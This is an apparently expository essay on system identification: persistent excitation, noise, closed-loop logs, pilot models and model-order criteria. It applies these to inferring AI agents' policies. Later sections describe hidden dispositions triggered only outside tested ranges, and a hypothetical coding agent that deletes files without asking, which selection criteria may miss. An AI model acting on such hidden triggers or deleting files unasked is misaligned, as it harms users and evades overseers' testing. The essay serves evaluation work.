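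For any weaker input, their proof constructs a system on which that input gives incomplete data. If the order is too low, some fixed weighted sum of n + L consecutive inputs is zero throughout the record. Shakouri and colleagues use those weights to build a controllable system and a starting state for which the output always equals the same weighted sum of L consecutive inputs. Nothing in the record then shows that the state could have varied independently of the input. The settled agents are a simple example, because their action always equals the observation and so the record also fits an agent with no memory. With a single input, almost every controllable system has some starting state from which a weaker input gives incomplete data.

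A weaker input can be enough for a particular system. Shakouri and colleagues give the example of a system that repeats its input two steps later. The inputs 1, 0, 0 give complete data on windows of length 1, although the lemma requires order 3. For the same reason, the survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) reports that persistent excitation is not a necessary condition for designing a controller from data. But a tester can exploit this only by knowing something about the system in advance.

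*Experiment Design for Set-membership Identification* (Shakouri, van Waarde and Camlibel, 2026) examines how much such knowledge helps when the tester can measure the whole state. With a single input, knowing a range for each coefficient doesn't reduce the required order, however narrow the ranges are, but with several inputs it sometimes does. In one example with two inputs and one state variable, ruling out a particular relation between the coefficients lets the tester use four samples instead of the five that persistent excitation would require.

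### Noise and the choice of inputs

Without noise, it matters only whether an input is varied enough, but with noise the size of the variation matters too. Suppose the tester lets the two agents settle and then lowers the observation from 1 to 0.9 instead of to 0. The input still has order 2, but the agents' next actions are 0.95 and 0.98, a difference of 0.03 instead of 0.3. With the same noise, the tester would need 100 times as many repetitions to separate the agents equally reliably, because averaging n repetitions reduces the noise's standard deviation only by a factor of √n.

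Chatzikiriakos, Jamieson and Iannelli (2025), in *High Effort, Low Gain*, calculated how much a tester can gain by choosing the inputs well. The tester can measure the state and must identify the true system from a finite list of linear systems. Noise disturbs the state, and the input's average power (its mean square) is limited. For each rival to the true system, they divide the squared difference between the two systems' predictions at each step by the noise variance, then add up the results over the whole test. For any method with an error rate of at most δ, the expected total must be at least 2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) for every rival, which is about 4.2 at an error rate of 5%.

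The bound gives the approximate figures below for the two agents when the first is the true one. The observations have size 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

| Observations | Contribution of the input per step | Contribution of the noise per step | Minimum number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1, after settling | 0 | 0.12 | 35 |
| Random 1 or −1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 18 |
| Alternating 1 and −1 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 15 |

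Noise inside the agent can partly replace varied test inputs. It pushes the action away from its settled value, and the tester can infer α from how quickly the action returns. Recording errors would not help in this way, because they do not affect what the agent does next.

Alternation is the best input for separating these two agents, but it saves only about three steps compared with coin tosses. In general, the best input puts all its power into the pattern that separates the candidates most clearly, while a random input spreads its power evenly over all patterns. The gain from using the best input therefore depends on how much more informative that pattern is than the average one (the ratio of the largest to the mean eigenvalue of a matrix that compares the candidates).

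Chatzikiriakos and colleagues give two examples that show how much this ratio can vary. In the first, two candidates have a single input and differ in one coefficient, which is 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other. All input patterns are equally informative, so random inputs are optimal. The second example adds d inputs, each driving a separate part of the system that is the same in both candidates. A random input then puts most of its power into parts the tester already knows, and the best input is d + 1 times as informative as a random one, or ten times with nine irrelevant inputs.

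The best input depends on which candidate is true, which the tester doesn't know. Chatzikiriakos and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive method that picks a likely candidate, designs the best input for it, and repeats as the data come in. They prove that, as the permitted error rate approaches zero, the method needs at most a constant factor more data than the theoretical minimum. In simulations, it clearly outperformed random inputs when four candidates differed in only two respects, but the advantage was much smaller when the list contained 20 randomly generated rivals.

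Adaptive design thus helps most when the tester already knows where the uncertainty lies. It also relies on the list being complete. The alternating input best separates the two agents above, but it would not separate the first from the agent with α = 0.8 and β = 0.6.

### Agents that are not linear

Even a small departure from linearity changes what counts as a varied input. Suppose an agent adds a constant c to its response, so that a(t) = βo(t) + c. If c is known to be zero, a constant observation of 1 determines β, but otherwise it determines only β + c. Padoan, Eising and Markovsky (2025), in *From Time Series to Affine Systems*, adapt persistent excitation to such agents by adding a row of ones to the input's Hankel matrix and requiring all the rows to be independent. They argue that the usual definition is tailored to linear systems and is not a general measure of how informative an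 input is.

A broader model class allows any known functions of the observations and past actions, which engineers call features, and assumes only that the action is a weighted sum of them:

a(t) = θ₁φ₁(t) + θ₂φ₂(t) + … + θₖφₖ(t)

The data can be arranged in a table with one row for each time step and one column for each feature. Noise-free data determine the weights θ if and only if the columns are linearly independent. For the agent with a habit, the columns are a(t−1) and o(t), which become identical once the agent has settled if the observation is always 1. When there is noise, the columns must also be far from dependent. The table's smallest singular value measures this distance, and Mania, Jordan and Recht (2020), in *Active Learning for Nonlinear System Identification with Guarantees*, require it to grow with the square root of the number of steps.

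The features have to vary independently, and a varied input doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose the features are o(t), its square and a constant. If each observation is set to 1 or −1 by a coin toss, the observations can be persistently exciting of any order, but the square is always 1. The test then can't distinguish an agent that outputs o(t) + 1 from one that outputs o(t) + o(t)². To distinguish them, the test would need a third observation value, such as 0 or 2.

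Random inputs are enough for some nonlinear agents. Musavi, Guo and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Finite Sample Identification of Analytic Nonlinear Systems* for stable systems whose state the tester can measure and whose features are real-analytic. A feature is real-analytic if a power series describes it around every point, as is true of polynomials, sines and exponentials. The error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples, as for linear systems. The inputs must not be restricted to isolated values, so the coin tosses don't qualify.

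A few experiments can also be enough when the form of the equations is known. Sontag's *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification* showed that 2r + 1 exact experiments can reveal everything knowable about r unknown parameters, so three parameters need at most seven experiments.

Real-analytic functions are favourable because their values on any small interval determine them everywhere. Other functions, even very smooth ones, lack this property, since a function can be exactly zero over a long range and then begin to rise. Musavi and colleagues give examples of non-analytic systems in which random inputs fail.

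### An agent that reverses its rule

Now take an agent whose action equals its observation as long as the observation is at most 10. Above 10, it does the opposite:

a(t) = o(t) if o(t) ≤ 10
a(t) = −o(t) if o(t) > 10

An observation above 10 triggers the reversal, so the reversal is a hidden disposition if no test observation exceeds 10. Suppose the tester uses a million random observations between −1 and 1. These inputs are exciting of a very high order, and the model a(t) = o(t) fits all the data perfectly. It also passes a check on fresh data from the same range. But at an observation of 11, the model predicts an action of 11, while the agent produces −11.

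A tester who suspected a reversal at 10 could include it in the model by using one feature for observations up to 10 and another for those above. The second column of the table would then contain only zeros, so the tester would at least see that the second feature's weight is unknown. Without that suspicion, the tester would leave out the second feature, and nothing in the data would show that it was missing.

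Even when an agent changes its behaviour gradually, small observations can give too little warning to detect in practice. Suppose an agent's action is o − 2κo/(1 + exp(−2(o − 10))), so that it reverses its action at large observations if κ = 1 and does not if κ = 0. This function is real-analytic, so random observations between −1 and 1 are eventually enough to determine κ. But at an observation of 1, the two versions differ by only 0.00000003. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about ten trillion observations of 1 just to bring the standard error down to the size of that difference. At an observation of 11, the versions differ by more than 19, so a single test is enough.

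Linear agents don't have this problem because they satisfy superposition, which means that their responses add up and scale with the inputs. A short experiment with small inputs therefore determines the response to inputs of any size. This is why the nine-step test could predict the response to an observation of 3 when the largest observation in the record was 1. But the data can support superposition only in the range they cover, and the threshold agent also satisfies it between −1 and 1.

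*Nonlinear System Identification* (Schoukens and Ljung, 2019) compares a linear model to a flat surface, which a few points determine. A nonlinear model may be a surface of any shape, so a tester who samples one region cannot infer the rest without some physical insight into its form. Schoukens and Ljung advise engineers to cover the whole range in which they intend to use the model and to avoid extrapolation "at all cost".

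Common engineering practice can make a hidden reversal harder to find. *A Bird's Eye View of Nonlinear System Identification* (2019) explains that engineers who want a linear model keep the input small so that nonlinear effects don't appear in the data. A nonlinear model requires large variations, which are often difficult or unsafe to produce. Engineers often compromise by running several small tests around different operating points, but these tests can only reveal a reversal near one of those points.

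The trigger may also depend on the agent's memory, and then the most varied input does not always reveal the most. Mania and colleagues describe a system that amounts to an agent whose action is a list of d numbers. Each action is half the previous one plus the observation, which has a length of at most 1. Once an action is longer than 1.5, an unknown rule takes over. If d is large, random observations rarely point in the same direction, so the actions stay at a length of about 1.15 and the tester would have to wait a very long time to see the unknown rule. Repeating the same observation gives actions of length 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so the third action is already long enough to trigger the rule. A constant input is therefore the better test here, although it told the tester little about the agents with a habit.

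Mania and colleagues propose a method that deliberately searches for such regions. It plans a sequence of inputs that should lead to the features about which the data provide the least information, tries to follow that plan, and then updates the model. They prove that the error falls as the inverse square root of the number of samples, as in ordinary regression. But their proof assumes that the tester knows all the features, that the features change smoothly, that suitable inputs can reach every combination of them, and that a reasonable first estimate is available. The method can explore a region that the model marks as uncertain, but nothing directs it toward a reversal that the model leaves out.

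Without superposition or a known list of features, the tester has to cover the possible inputs directly. If an agent's action depends on its last three observations, and each can be any whole number from −20 to 20, there are 68,921 combinations to try, whereas nine samples were enough for the linear agent with two memory traces. Superposition has no clear meaning for a language model, because prompts can't be added together like numbers. To draw conclusions about untried prompts, testers need some other assumption about how the model's responses to different prompts are related.

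## Agents observed while acting in their environment

In the tests described so far, the tester chose what the agent observed. A log of an agent at work records a closed loop, in which the agent's actions help determine what it observes next. For example, when a coding agent edits a file and runs the code's test suite, the error messages it reads depend on its edit. The observations in such a log may vary widely and still add very little information beyond the agent's past actions.

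Take the agent with a habit, a(t) = αa(t−1) + βo(t) + e(t), and put it in an environment that returns each action one step later, multiplied by a fixed gain g:

o(t) = g·a(t−1)

Substituting this into the agent's rule gives

a(t) = (α + βg)a(t−1) + e(t)

The record depends on the agent's coefficients only through the sum α + βg. Suppose g = 1, and one agent has α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, while another has α = 0.1 and β = 0.6. After an action of 1, both produce a next action of 0.7 plus noise. Habit contributes 0.5 and the observation 0.2 in the first agent, compared with 0.1 and 0.6 in the second. A longer record would not distinguish the two agents. If g changes to 0.5, the sums become 0.6 and 0.4, and the records differ.

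Gustavsson and colleagues studied this problem for industrial processes. Their unknown system is a process such as a ship, and a controller provides the feedback by setting the rudder according to the ship's heading. Here the agent is the unknown system and the environment provides the feedback, even if the agent's job is to control something. The algebra is the same in both cases. If the pair (α, β) fits the record, so does (α − cg, β + c) for any number c. With g = 1, setting c = 0.4 turns the first agent into the second.

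Because o(t) is always a fixed multiple of a(t−1), the two columns from which the tester would estimate β and α are linearly dependent. This is true even though noise keeps the actions varying, so the observations can be persistently exciting of a high order. From knowing g exactly, the tester can learn only which pairs of β and α fit equally well.

### Estimates that describe the environment

Correlation and spectral analysis can fail even more badly, because they measure how two records move together without assuming that causes come before effects. Gustavsson and colleagues give an example in which such a method returns the inverse of the feedback. In the agent's case, the feedback is the environment's response, o(t+1) = g·a(t), so a(t) = o(t+1)/g holds exactly. With g = 0.5, the method finds that every action is twice the next observation, whichever agent produced the log. The fit is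 perfect, but it describes the environment in reverse rather than the agent's policy.

A tester can exclude this solution by allowing only models in which actions depend on present and past observations, but the confusion between α and β remains.

An outside disturbance d(t) reduces the error. If o(t) = g·a(t−1) + d(t), the spectral estimate is a weighted average of the agent's true response and the inverse of the environment's. The weights depend on the disturbance's strength relative to the agent's own noise. The table shows the result for very slow changes with g = 1, where the agent's true response is β/(1 − α).

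| Standard deviation of the disturbance | First agent (true response 0.40) | Second agent (true response 0.67) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Equal to that of the agent's noise | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Ten times that of the agent's noise | 0.42 | 0.67 |

When the disturbance and the noise are equally strong, the estimates even put the two agents in the wrong order.

### Equally good fits with a longer memory

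Suppose the environment takes one step longer to react, so that o(t) = a(t−2). The two agents now behave differently:

First agent: a(t) = 0.5a(t−1) + 0.2a(t−2) + e(t)
Second agent: a(t) = 0.1a(t−1) + 0.6a(t−2) + e(t)

A tester who knows the delay, and knows that the agent's habit involves only its last action, can, without a disturbance or a second environment, read β from the weight on the older action.

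However, a third agent might ignore its observations and have a habit that covers its last two actions, with weights of 0.5 and 0.2. Its record would look exactly like the first agent's. A tester who assumed that the habit covered only the last action would report a responsiveness of 0.2, with a small margin of error, even though the agent's true responsiveness is zero.

Gustavsson and colleagues proved that this problem is general when the feedback is linear, unchanging and free of noise. In the example, o(t) − a(t−2) is zero at every step, so adding any multiple of this difference, or of its earlier values, to the agent's rule leaves the record unchanged. Subtracting 0.2 times the difference turns the first agent into the third. A tester may find a unique best fit within a small model class, but can't confirm from the record that the agent belongs to that class. The tester therefore can't,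 in general, use the same data to check whether the agent was identifiable. Testing the model on a held-back part of the log doesn't help, because the difference is zero there too.

For systems with one input and one output, Gustavsson and colleagues give an exact condition on the delay and the number of past terms. For agents, leaving aside cases in which factors cancel, the environment must meet at least one of two requirements. Either the newest observation the agent uses depends on an action older than any past action the agent uses, or the environment's output depends on at least as many of its own earlier outputs as the agent uses observations. An environment with some inertia, such as o(t) = 0.5o(t−1) + a(t−1), meets the second requirement for an agent that uses one past action and one observation.

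Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, in *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems*, prove a similar result for systems with several inputs and outputs. If the feedback is complex enough relative to the model class, the system's own noise is enough to identify it, and the tester doesn't have to disturb every channel. An agent without noise couldn't be identified this way, because if it started at rest in the environment above, it would stay at rest.

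### Ways to separate habit from responsiveness

The most direct remedy is independent variation in the environment. With a disturbance d(t), the agent's behaviour becomes

a(t) = (α + βg)a(t−1) + βd(t) + e(t)

The disturbance reaches the agent only through the observation, so its effect on the action reveals β. The tester doesn't have to record d(t) separately. The tester can fit the actions to the logged observations and past actions as if there were no feedback, which *System Identification, Lecture 8* (Pelckmans, 2010) calls the "direct" method. This works if the loop is stable, contains a delay, and receives a sufficiently varied disturbance that is independent of the agent's noise. If that noise has a standard deviation of 1, a disturbance with the same standard deviation gives β a standard error of about 0.03 after 1,000 steps. A disturbance a tenth as large raises the standard error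 to about 0.32, too large to tell the two agents apart.

The independence assumption can easily fail. Suppose the first agent also learns of each disturbance through a channel that the log omits, and adds 0.4d(t) to its action. The tester would mistake this term for part of the response to the observation and estimate α = 0.1 and β = 0.6, which are the second agent's coefficients. *From closed-loop identification to dynamic networks* reports that the direct method also fails when the sensors are noisy. If the log records each of the first agent's observations with a random error as large as the disturbance, the estimates approach α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, and more data would not correct them.

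A tester who injects the disturbance d(t) can draw it from a random number generator, which makes it independent of the agent's noise. If they record it exactly, errors in the logged observations matter less, because they can measure how the actions change with d(t) rather than with those observations. To find α from that relationship, they also need to know g. This "indirect" method first identifies the whole loop and then removes the known effect of the feedback.

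Gustavsson and colleagues report two experiments on the supertanker *Sea Swift* in the Indian Ocean, which engineers ran to learn how the rudder affected the heading. The first lasted 78 minutes and used no feedback. In the second, which lasted 59 minutes, a controller steered the ship while the engineers added a disturbance to the rudder. The models from the two experiments had similar coefficients and accuracy. The variance of the heading was only about a quarter as large in the second experiment, so the ship could stay closer to its course.

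Feedback can even make an experiment more informative when there is a limit on how much the output may vary. Gustavsson and colleagues recommend using feedback to reduce the variation as far as possible, then adding a random disturbance until the variation reaches the limit. For the first agent, an environment with g = −2.5 cancels the habit. If the variance of the actions may be at most twice that of the noise, the disturbance can then have twice the variance that independent random observations could have, and the tester would need half as many steps to estimate β equally well. Choosing this gain requires some knowledge of α and β, so in practice the tester would have to start from a rough estimate.

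If disturbances are impractical, the tester can observe the agent in several environments. With gains of 1 and 0.5, the first agent's record gives two equations:

α + β = 0.7
α + 0.5β = 0.6

Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.5β = 0.1, so β = 0.2 and α = 0.5. Pelckmans shows that a unique solution exists if and only if the two gains differ. The closer the gains are, the more data the tester needs. With gains of 1 and 0.5 and 1,000 steps in each environment, the standard error of β is about 0.07. With gains of 1 and 0.9, the tester would need about 23 times as many steps for the same accuracy.

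Inferring an agent's policy may require more environments if the agent has more observation channels. According to Gustavsson and colleagues' theorem, when there is no outside disturbance, a guarantee that covers every linear agent requires at least 1 + (number of observation channels)/(number of action channels) environments. An agent with three observation channels and one action channel therefore requires at least four. With one independent disturbance, the minimum falls to two, and with a separate disturbance in each observation channel, one environment is enough.

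Finally, the tester may already know one of the coefficients. If they know that α = 0.5, then a sum of 0.7 with g = 1 implies β = 0.2. This knowledge has to come from outside the log, and any error in it carries over to the estimate of β. If the true α is 0.4, then β is 0.3.

### People controlling vehicles

Researchers have dealt with these problems for decades when measuring how people steer vehicles. In the standard "compensatory" task, a person watches a display of the error between a target and the vehicle's position, and moves a stick to keep the error near zero. The person is the agent, and the vehicle is part of the environment. *Human Pilot Dynamics in Compensatory Systems* (McRuer, Graham et al., 1965) reports experiments of this kind with different vehicle dynamics and target signals.

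*Manual Control Cybernetics* (Mulder, Pool and colleagues, 2017) reviews this research. The target usually follows a sum of sine waves, which looks random to the operator, but the experimenter knows its frequencies and can compare the stick's movement with the displayed error at each of them. Because the operator's noise is unrelated to the target signal, it averages out and doesn't bias the estimate of the operator's response towards the inverse of the vehicle's dynamics.

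The signal has to look random because people change their behaviour when they can predict it. Mulder and colleagues describe an experiment with regular and irregular combinations of two to four sine waves. A model without anticipation predicted equal performance on both, but people followed the regular signals better, with a response delay close to zero. In some tasks the display shows the target and the vehicle separately, and the operator may respond to each differently. The experimenter then needs two independent disturbances, one that moves the target and one that acts on the vehicle.

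Routine flight records often lack an outside disturbance signal. Wingrove (1971), in *Comparison of Methods for Identifying Pilot Describing Functions from Closed-Loop Operating Records*, tested three methods on a simulated pilot whose response was known. With a moderate outside disturbance, all three methods estimated that response closely. Without one, the estimates moved towards the negative inverse of the aircraft's response (negative because the pilot acts against the error). This bias was smallest when the fitted model had the same form as the simulated pilot.

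Wingrove also used the pilot's reaction delay to reduce the bias. Wingrove and Edwards (1968), in *Measurement of Pilot Describing Functions from Flight Test Data*, had shown that shifting the input record by this delay before fitting helps. The shift leaves out recent inputs, which can't yet have affected the pilot's output. It works well if the noise at one moment is nearly unrelated to the noise one delay earlier. With noise that changes more slowly, the bias returns.

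Wingrove then applied the three methods to 12 minutes of data from a real pilot controlling the pitch of a simulated jet transport, with eight sine waves as the disturbance. All three gave similar results and left about 14.5% of the pilot's output unexplained. They also agreed with the standard sine-wave analysis, except at low frequencies, where the standard results were scattered.

A simulated formation-flying task had no significant outside disturbance. The pilot could respond to the aircraft's roll angle and to its sideways position, but the two were perfectly correlated because one determined the other. Of the three methods, only the most restricted had a unique solution. It predicted oscillations at about 0.5 and 1.75 radians per second, which also appeared in the simulator recordings. This agreement is weak evidence about the pilot, because the oscillations come from the pilot and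 aircraft together, and Gustavsson and colleagues' proof implies that other pilot models could reproduce them equally well.

Human operators also show why using several environments can fail: an agent may change its policy to suit each one. According to the crossover model, which Mulder and colleagues call seminal, operators adapt to the vehicle so that the two together behave in nearly the same way whichever vehicle it is. Around the frequencies that matter most for control, the vehicle moves at a speed proportional to the error shown a fraction of a second earlier. To achieve this, operators move the stick in proportion to the error if it sets the vehicle's speed, but respond mainly to how fast the error is changing if it sets the acceleration.

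Suppose the first agent adapted in a similar way and kept βg at 0.2 in every environment. Its β would be 0.2 when g = 1 and 0.4 when g = 0.5, and the tester would measure a sum of 0.7 both times. If the tester assumed fixed coefficients, solving the two equations would give α = 0.7 and β = 0. The tester would conclude that the agent ignores its observations, even though it adjusts its response to them precisely.

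An agent that adapts can still have a single policy, because a policy depends on the agent's whole history and can include a rule for adapting. But the model class would have to include that rule to capture the policy. Mulder and colleagues show preliminary results from three runs in which the vehicle's dynamics changed halfway through. The operator's response changed in the direction theory predicts, but later than would have been optimal, and also varied at other times. In *Manual Control with Pursuit Displays* (2019), they describe the crossover model as severely limited for realistic tasks.

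### Deployment logs of AI agents

The theorems above are about linear agents, but AI agents can produce the same ambiguity. Suppose a coding agent uses a tool that displays a warning after every delete command, and the log shows that after each deletion the agent stops and asks the user whether to continue. It may stop because it has just deleted something, or because it has read the warning. Both policies fit the log. If the tool showed no warnings, an agent with the first policy would still stop, while one with the second might continue deleting files.

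A model inferred from such logs can predict the agent well as long as the environment stays the same. To predict either of the two numerical agents with g = 1, the tester only needs to know that the sum is 0.7. But in an environment with g = 2, the sums become 0.9 and 1.3. The first agent's actions still die away after a disturbance, while the second agent's grow by 30% at every step. The tester can't tell from the original log which will happen.

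Real deployments contain some independent variation, since users change their minds and websites fail for reasons unrelated to the agent. This variation helps only where it breaks the link between the agent's action and the observation that normally follows. For example, if an agent pauses after deletions and a warning always appears after them, varied user requests won't show whether the warning causes the pause. A tester could investigate this by hiding the warning after randomly chosen deletions in a safe copy of the tool. Relying on accidental failures is riskier, because other conditions may change at the same time. If the warning goes missing only when the server is overloaded, the agent may also encounter slow responses that the log omits, and the tester could mistake its reaction to the delay for a reaction to the missing warning.

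Logs from several deployments can help for the same reason, if the agent follows the same policy in each. Developers may change the model, the system prompt or the available tools between deployments. If the log records these changes, the tester can treat the prompt and tools as further inputs and analyse each model version separately. Otherwise, a difference in behaviour may come from the agent rather than the environment. An agent may also adapt during a long task, as human operators do, so a model of the agent based only on its latest observation could be misleading.

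Language models allow an experiment that is not possible with a pilot. If the text in the context window is the model's entire state, a tester can copy a logged transcript up to just before a deletion, then sample the next action many times with and without the warning. The agent's past actions are the same in both versions, so any systematic difference must come from the warning. The result applies to the deployed agent only if the tester uses the same model version, sampling settings and hidden instructions, and the agent has no memory outside the transcript. The edited transcript should also be one that could plausibly occur, because the model may react to signs of editing as well as to the missing warning.

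## Estimating how much memory and structure an agent has

Many of the methods described so far require the tester to know how much memory an agent has. The fundamental lemma requires an upper limit on the number of state variables, and a tester who assumes that a habit depends only on the last action can mistake a longer habit for a response to the environment. Sometimes the tester can estimate the amount of memory from the data by estimating the model order, which for a linear agent is the number of state variables in the smallest model that reproduces its behaviour.

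### Reading the order from a table of responses

In the 1960s, the engineers Ho and Kalman showed how to find a linear system's order, and a complete model of it, from its impulse response. Take the agent with two memory traces again. After a single observation of 1, its actions are 2, 0.7, 0.29, 0.133 and 0.0641. The tester arranges them in a Hankel matrix, with pasts as rows and futures as columns:

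| When the agent observed the 1 | Next action | Second action | Third action |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ago | 2 | 0.7 | 0.29 |
| Two steps ago | 0.7 | 0.29 | 0.133 |
| Three steps ago | 0.29 | 0.133 | 0.0641 |

Each row lists what the agent will do after a particular past if it observes only zeros from then on. The third row equals 0.7 times the second minus 0.1 times the first, so only two rows are independent and the rank is 2. In a larger table, each additional row would follow from the two above it by the same formula, so the rank would stay at 2.

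The rank equals the order because the past can affect the future only through the state. The table is therefore a product of two smaller tables. One gives the values of the two state variables after each past, and the other gives the actions that each state variable leads to. The rank of this product can't exceed the number of state variables. Parts of the state that the input can't change or the output doesn't show, such as the bias and the tally discussed earlier, add nothing to the rank.

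To obtain a model, the tester splits the table into two such factors. *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* (2018) gives the general procedure, but here a simple choice works. Let the state be the next two actions that the agent would take if it observed only zeros. An observation of 1 then produces the state (2, 0.7), as the first row shows. Waiting one step moves the agent down a row, from (2, 0.7) to (0.7, 0.29), and waiting another moves it to (0.29, 0.133). Only one matrix A makes both moves, and it gives the model

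s₁(t+1) = s₂(t) + 2o(t)
s₂(t+1) = −0.1s₁(t) + 0.7s₂(t) + 0.7o(t)
a(t) = s₁(t)

These describe the same agent as the two memory traces, but in different coordinates. The eigenvalues of A are 0.5 and 0.2, the rates at which the two traces fade.

If the table is too small, its rank can be lower than the agent's order. For example, if an agent repeats each observation ten steps later, its first nine responses to a pulse are zero, so a table with three rows and three columns contains only zeros and has rank 0. But the agent needs ten state variables to store the observations in between. The rank of a finite table therefore gives only a lower bound on the order, and no finite set of data gives an upper bound.

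### How noise hides a weak memory

With noisy data, the rows are almost never exact sums of one another, so the rank is as high as the size of the table allows. Testers therefore look at the singular values instead. The singular value decomposition writes a table as a sum of simple patterns, each of rank 1, and the singular values are their strengths. Without noise, the number of nonzero singular values is the rank. The singular values of the table above are 2.295, 0.059 and 0.

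Suppose the tester measures each response with an error of at most 0.03 and records 2.03, 0.68, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.07. The singular values become 2.32, 0.076 and 0.018. The tester has to judge which reflect the agent and which reflect noise. The drop after the second value suggests an order of 2, but the much larger drop after the first suggests an order of 1.

*Minimal Order Recovery through Rank-adaptive Identification* (Zheng, Jedra and Proutière, 2025) gives a rule for this decision. The tester discards every singular value below a threshold, which must be at least twice the largest singular value of the error in the table. The paper proves that this rule never overestimates the order. The rule gives the correct order if the threshold is also at most two thirds of the smallest nonzero singular value of the true table.

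In the example, the error has size 0.057, so the threshold is at least 0.11 and the rule gives an order of 1. The rule would find the second state variable only if the threshold were below 0.039. The errors would then have to be about a third as large, which takes about eight times as many repetitions. In practice the tester doesn't know the exact error and uses a bound based on the noise level and the number of samples. The data needed grows with the inverse square of the smallest singular value, so if that value is halved, the tester needs four times as much data.

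As the data accumulate, the threshold falls and the estimated order rises. Zheng and colleagues simulated random systems with five state variables and noise a tenth as large as the input. The estimate reached 5 in all 20 trials after about 5,000 samples. They call the estimate the "effective rank" because it balances the error from estimating another pattern from noisy data against the error from leaving it out. It measures how much structure the data can support, which may be less than the agent has.

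The missing structure may hardly matter for prediction. An agent with a single trace that keeps 35% of its value at each step would respond to the pulse with 2, 0.7, 0.245, 0.086 and so on, which is never more than 0.05 from the true response. *Non-asymptotic Identification of LTI Systems from a Single Trajectory* proves that the amount of data needed to approximate a stable system's whole response depends on how slowly the response fades, not on how many state variables the system has. If the slowest part keeps 99% of its value at each step instead of 50%, the tester has to estimate roughly 70 times as many steps of the response.

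### The Akaike and Bayesian information criteria

For models that are not linear, testers often compare log-likelihoods. A model's log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the recorded actions. Adding parameters to a model can't lower its best log-likelihood, even if they describe only noise, so fit alone would always favour the largest model. Two standard criteria therefore subtract a cost that depends on the number of parameters k and, in one case, on the number of observations n:

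Akaike information criterion (AIC) = log-likelihood − k
Bayesian information criterion (BIC) = log-likelihood − (k/2) ln n

The tester chooses the model with the highest score. (Many textbooks multiply both formulas by −2 and choose the lowest.)

*Fast Algorithms and Efficient Statistics* explains that AIC is meant to select a model close to the truth, while BIC is meant to select the smallest model that contains the truth. BIC also approximates a Bayesian calculation of which model is most probable given the data.

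If a true model is among a finite number of candidates, BIC will select it given enough data. AIC may not, because its penalty per parameter doesn't grow with the data. In standard problems, AIC includes a useless extra parameter about 16% of the time, however long the record is, because it only requires the parameter to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1. With 1,000 observations, BIC requires a rise of about 3.5, which happens by chance less than 1% of the time. But *A Prediction Divergence Criterion for Model Selection* (2015) warns that in finite samples, criteria like BIC may choose models that are too small and predict worse.

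*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009) reports a proof by Yang that, in regression, no selection procedure can both find the true model reliably and achieve the best possible worst-case rate of prediction error. The survey adds that many problems have no true model to find. In those problems, AIC is the more natural choice. For time series, *Efficient and Consistent Data-Driven Model Selection for Time Series* (2021) reports that AIC regains its optimal predictive performance when the true model is outside the candidate family or the family is infinite.

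### An exceptional rule in 1,000 observations

Suppose a coding agent normally deletes a file without asking only 1% of the time, but does so 99% of the time when the file has a certain property. A tester with 1,000 observations compares a simple model with one that includes this exception. The exception adds three parameters, perhaps for the property, the value that triggers the exception and the new probability.

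Each time the rule applies and the agent deletes without asking, the larger model assigns the observed action a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.01, which raises the log-likelihood by ln 99, or about 4.6. For three parameters, BIC subtracts 1.5 × ln 1,000, or about 10.4, from the log-likelihood, and AIC subtracts 3.

| Times the rule applied | Gain in log-likelihood | BIC (cost 10.4) | AIC (cost 3) |
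|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | drop | keep |
| 2 | 9.2 | drop | keep |
| 3 | 13.8 | keep | keep |

A tester who uses BIC would therefore still report the simple model after once or twice seeing the agent delete a file without asking, under exactly the conditions that trigger the rule. A preference for simple models discards rare dispositions because selection depends on how much a rule improves prediction over the whole record, regardless of how much harm the action could do.

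AIC keeps the rule after one occurrence, but it would also keep many false ones. Even an agent with no exceptional rule would delete a file without asking in about ten of 1,000 observations. If the tester could find something unusual about the file each time, AIC would favour adding a separate rule for each accident.

Collecting more ordinary data helps if it triggers the rule often enough. If the rule applies once in every 1,000 observations, its gain grows in proportion to the number of observations while its penalty grows only logarithmically, so BIC should keep it after about 3,000 observations. But if the rule has applied only four times in a million observations, the gain is 18.4 and the penalty is 20.7, so BIC drops it. If the rule has never applied, the gain is zero and both criteria drop it.

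A better remedy, if the tester can restore the same conditions, is to repeat the odd case twice. If the agent deletes without asking in both repeats, the rule passes the BIC test after 1,002 observations. If it asks in both, the first deletion was probably an accident. The tester should therefore keep a list of the actions that were least probable under the chosen model, instead of treating them all as noise.

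Knowledge of the agent can also justify a smaller penalty. The BIC penalty in this example amounts to starting with odds of about 32,000 to 1 against the rule, and each occurrence improves the odds by a factor of 99. A tester with good reason to suspect such a trigger might start at 1,000 to 1 against, and two occurrences would then make the rule more likely than not.

### Behaviour without a natural memory length

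The idea of a true order assumes that the agent's memory has a definite size. *What do we mean by the dimensionality of behavior?* (Bialek, 2020) examines this assumption for animals and defines the dimensionality of behaviour as the smallest number of features of the past that give the best possible predictions of the future. This can be very different from the number of moving parts. For example, human speech uses about 100 muscles, but that doesn't make language 100-dimensional.

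For Gaussian processes, the simplest random processes, the dimensionality is the rank of a table of correlations between past and future behaviour, much as in Ho and Kalman's method. If the correlation between an animal's behaviour at two moments decays exponentially with the time between them, one variable is enough. A sum of two exponentials requires two variables. But if the correlation decays as a power of that time, no finite number of variables is enough, and the rank keeps growing as the tester analyses longer stretches of behaviour.

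Fruit flies seem to behave in this way. Bialek and Shaevitz (2023), in *Long time scales, individual differences, and scale invariance in animal behavior*, analysed hour-long recordings of 59 walking flies, with each video frame assigned to one of 122 behavioural states or to none. They found that the correlation in behaviour decayed with the time interval as a power law, from a few seconds to an hour. According to their fitted exponent, the correlation falls by about 22% whenever the interval doubles, whether from 10 to 20 seconds or from 20 to 40 minutes. An exponential decay would instead have a typical time after which most of the correlation was gone.

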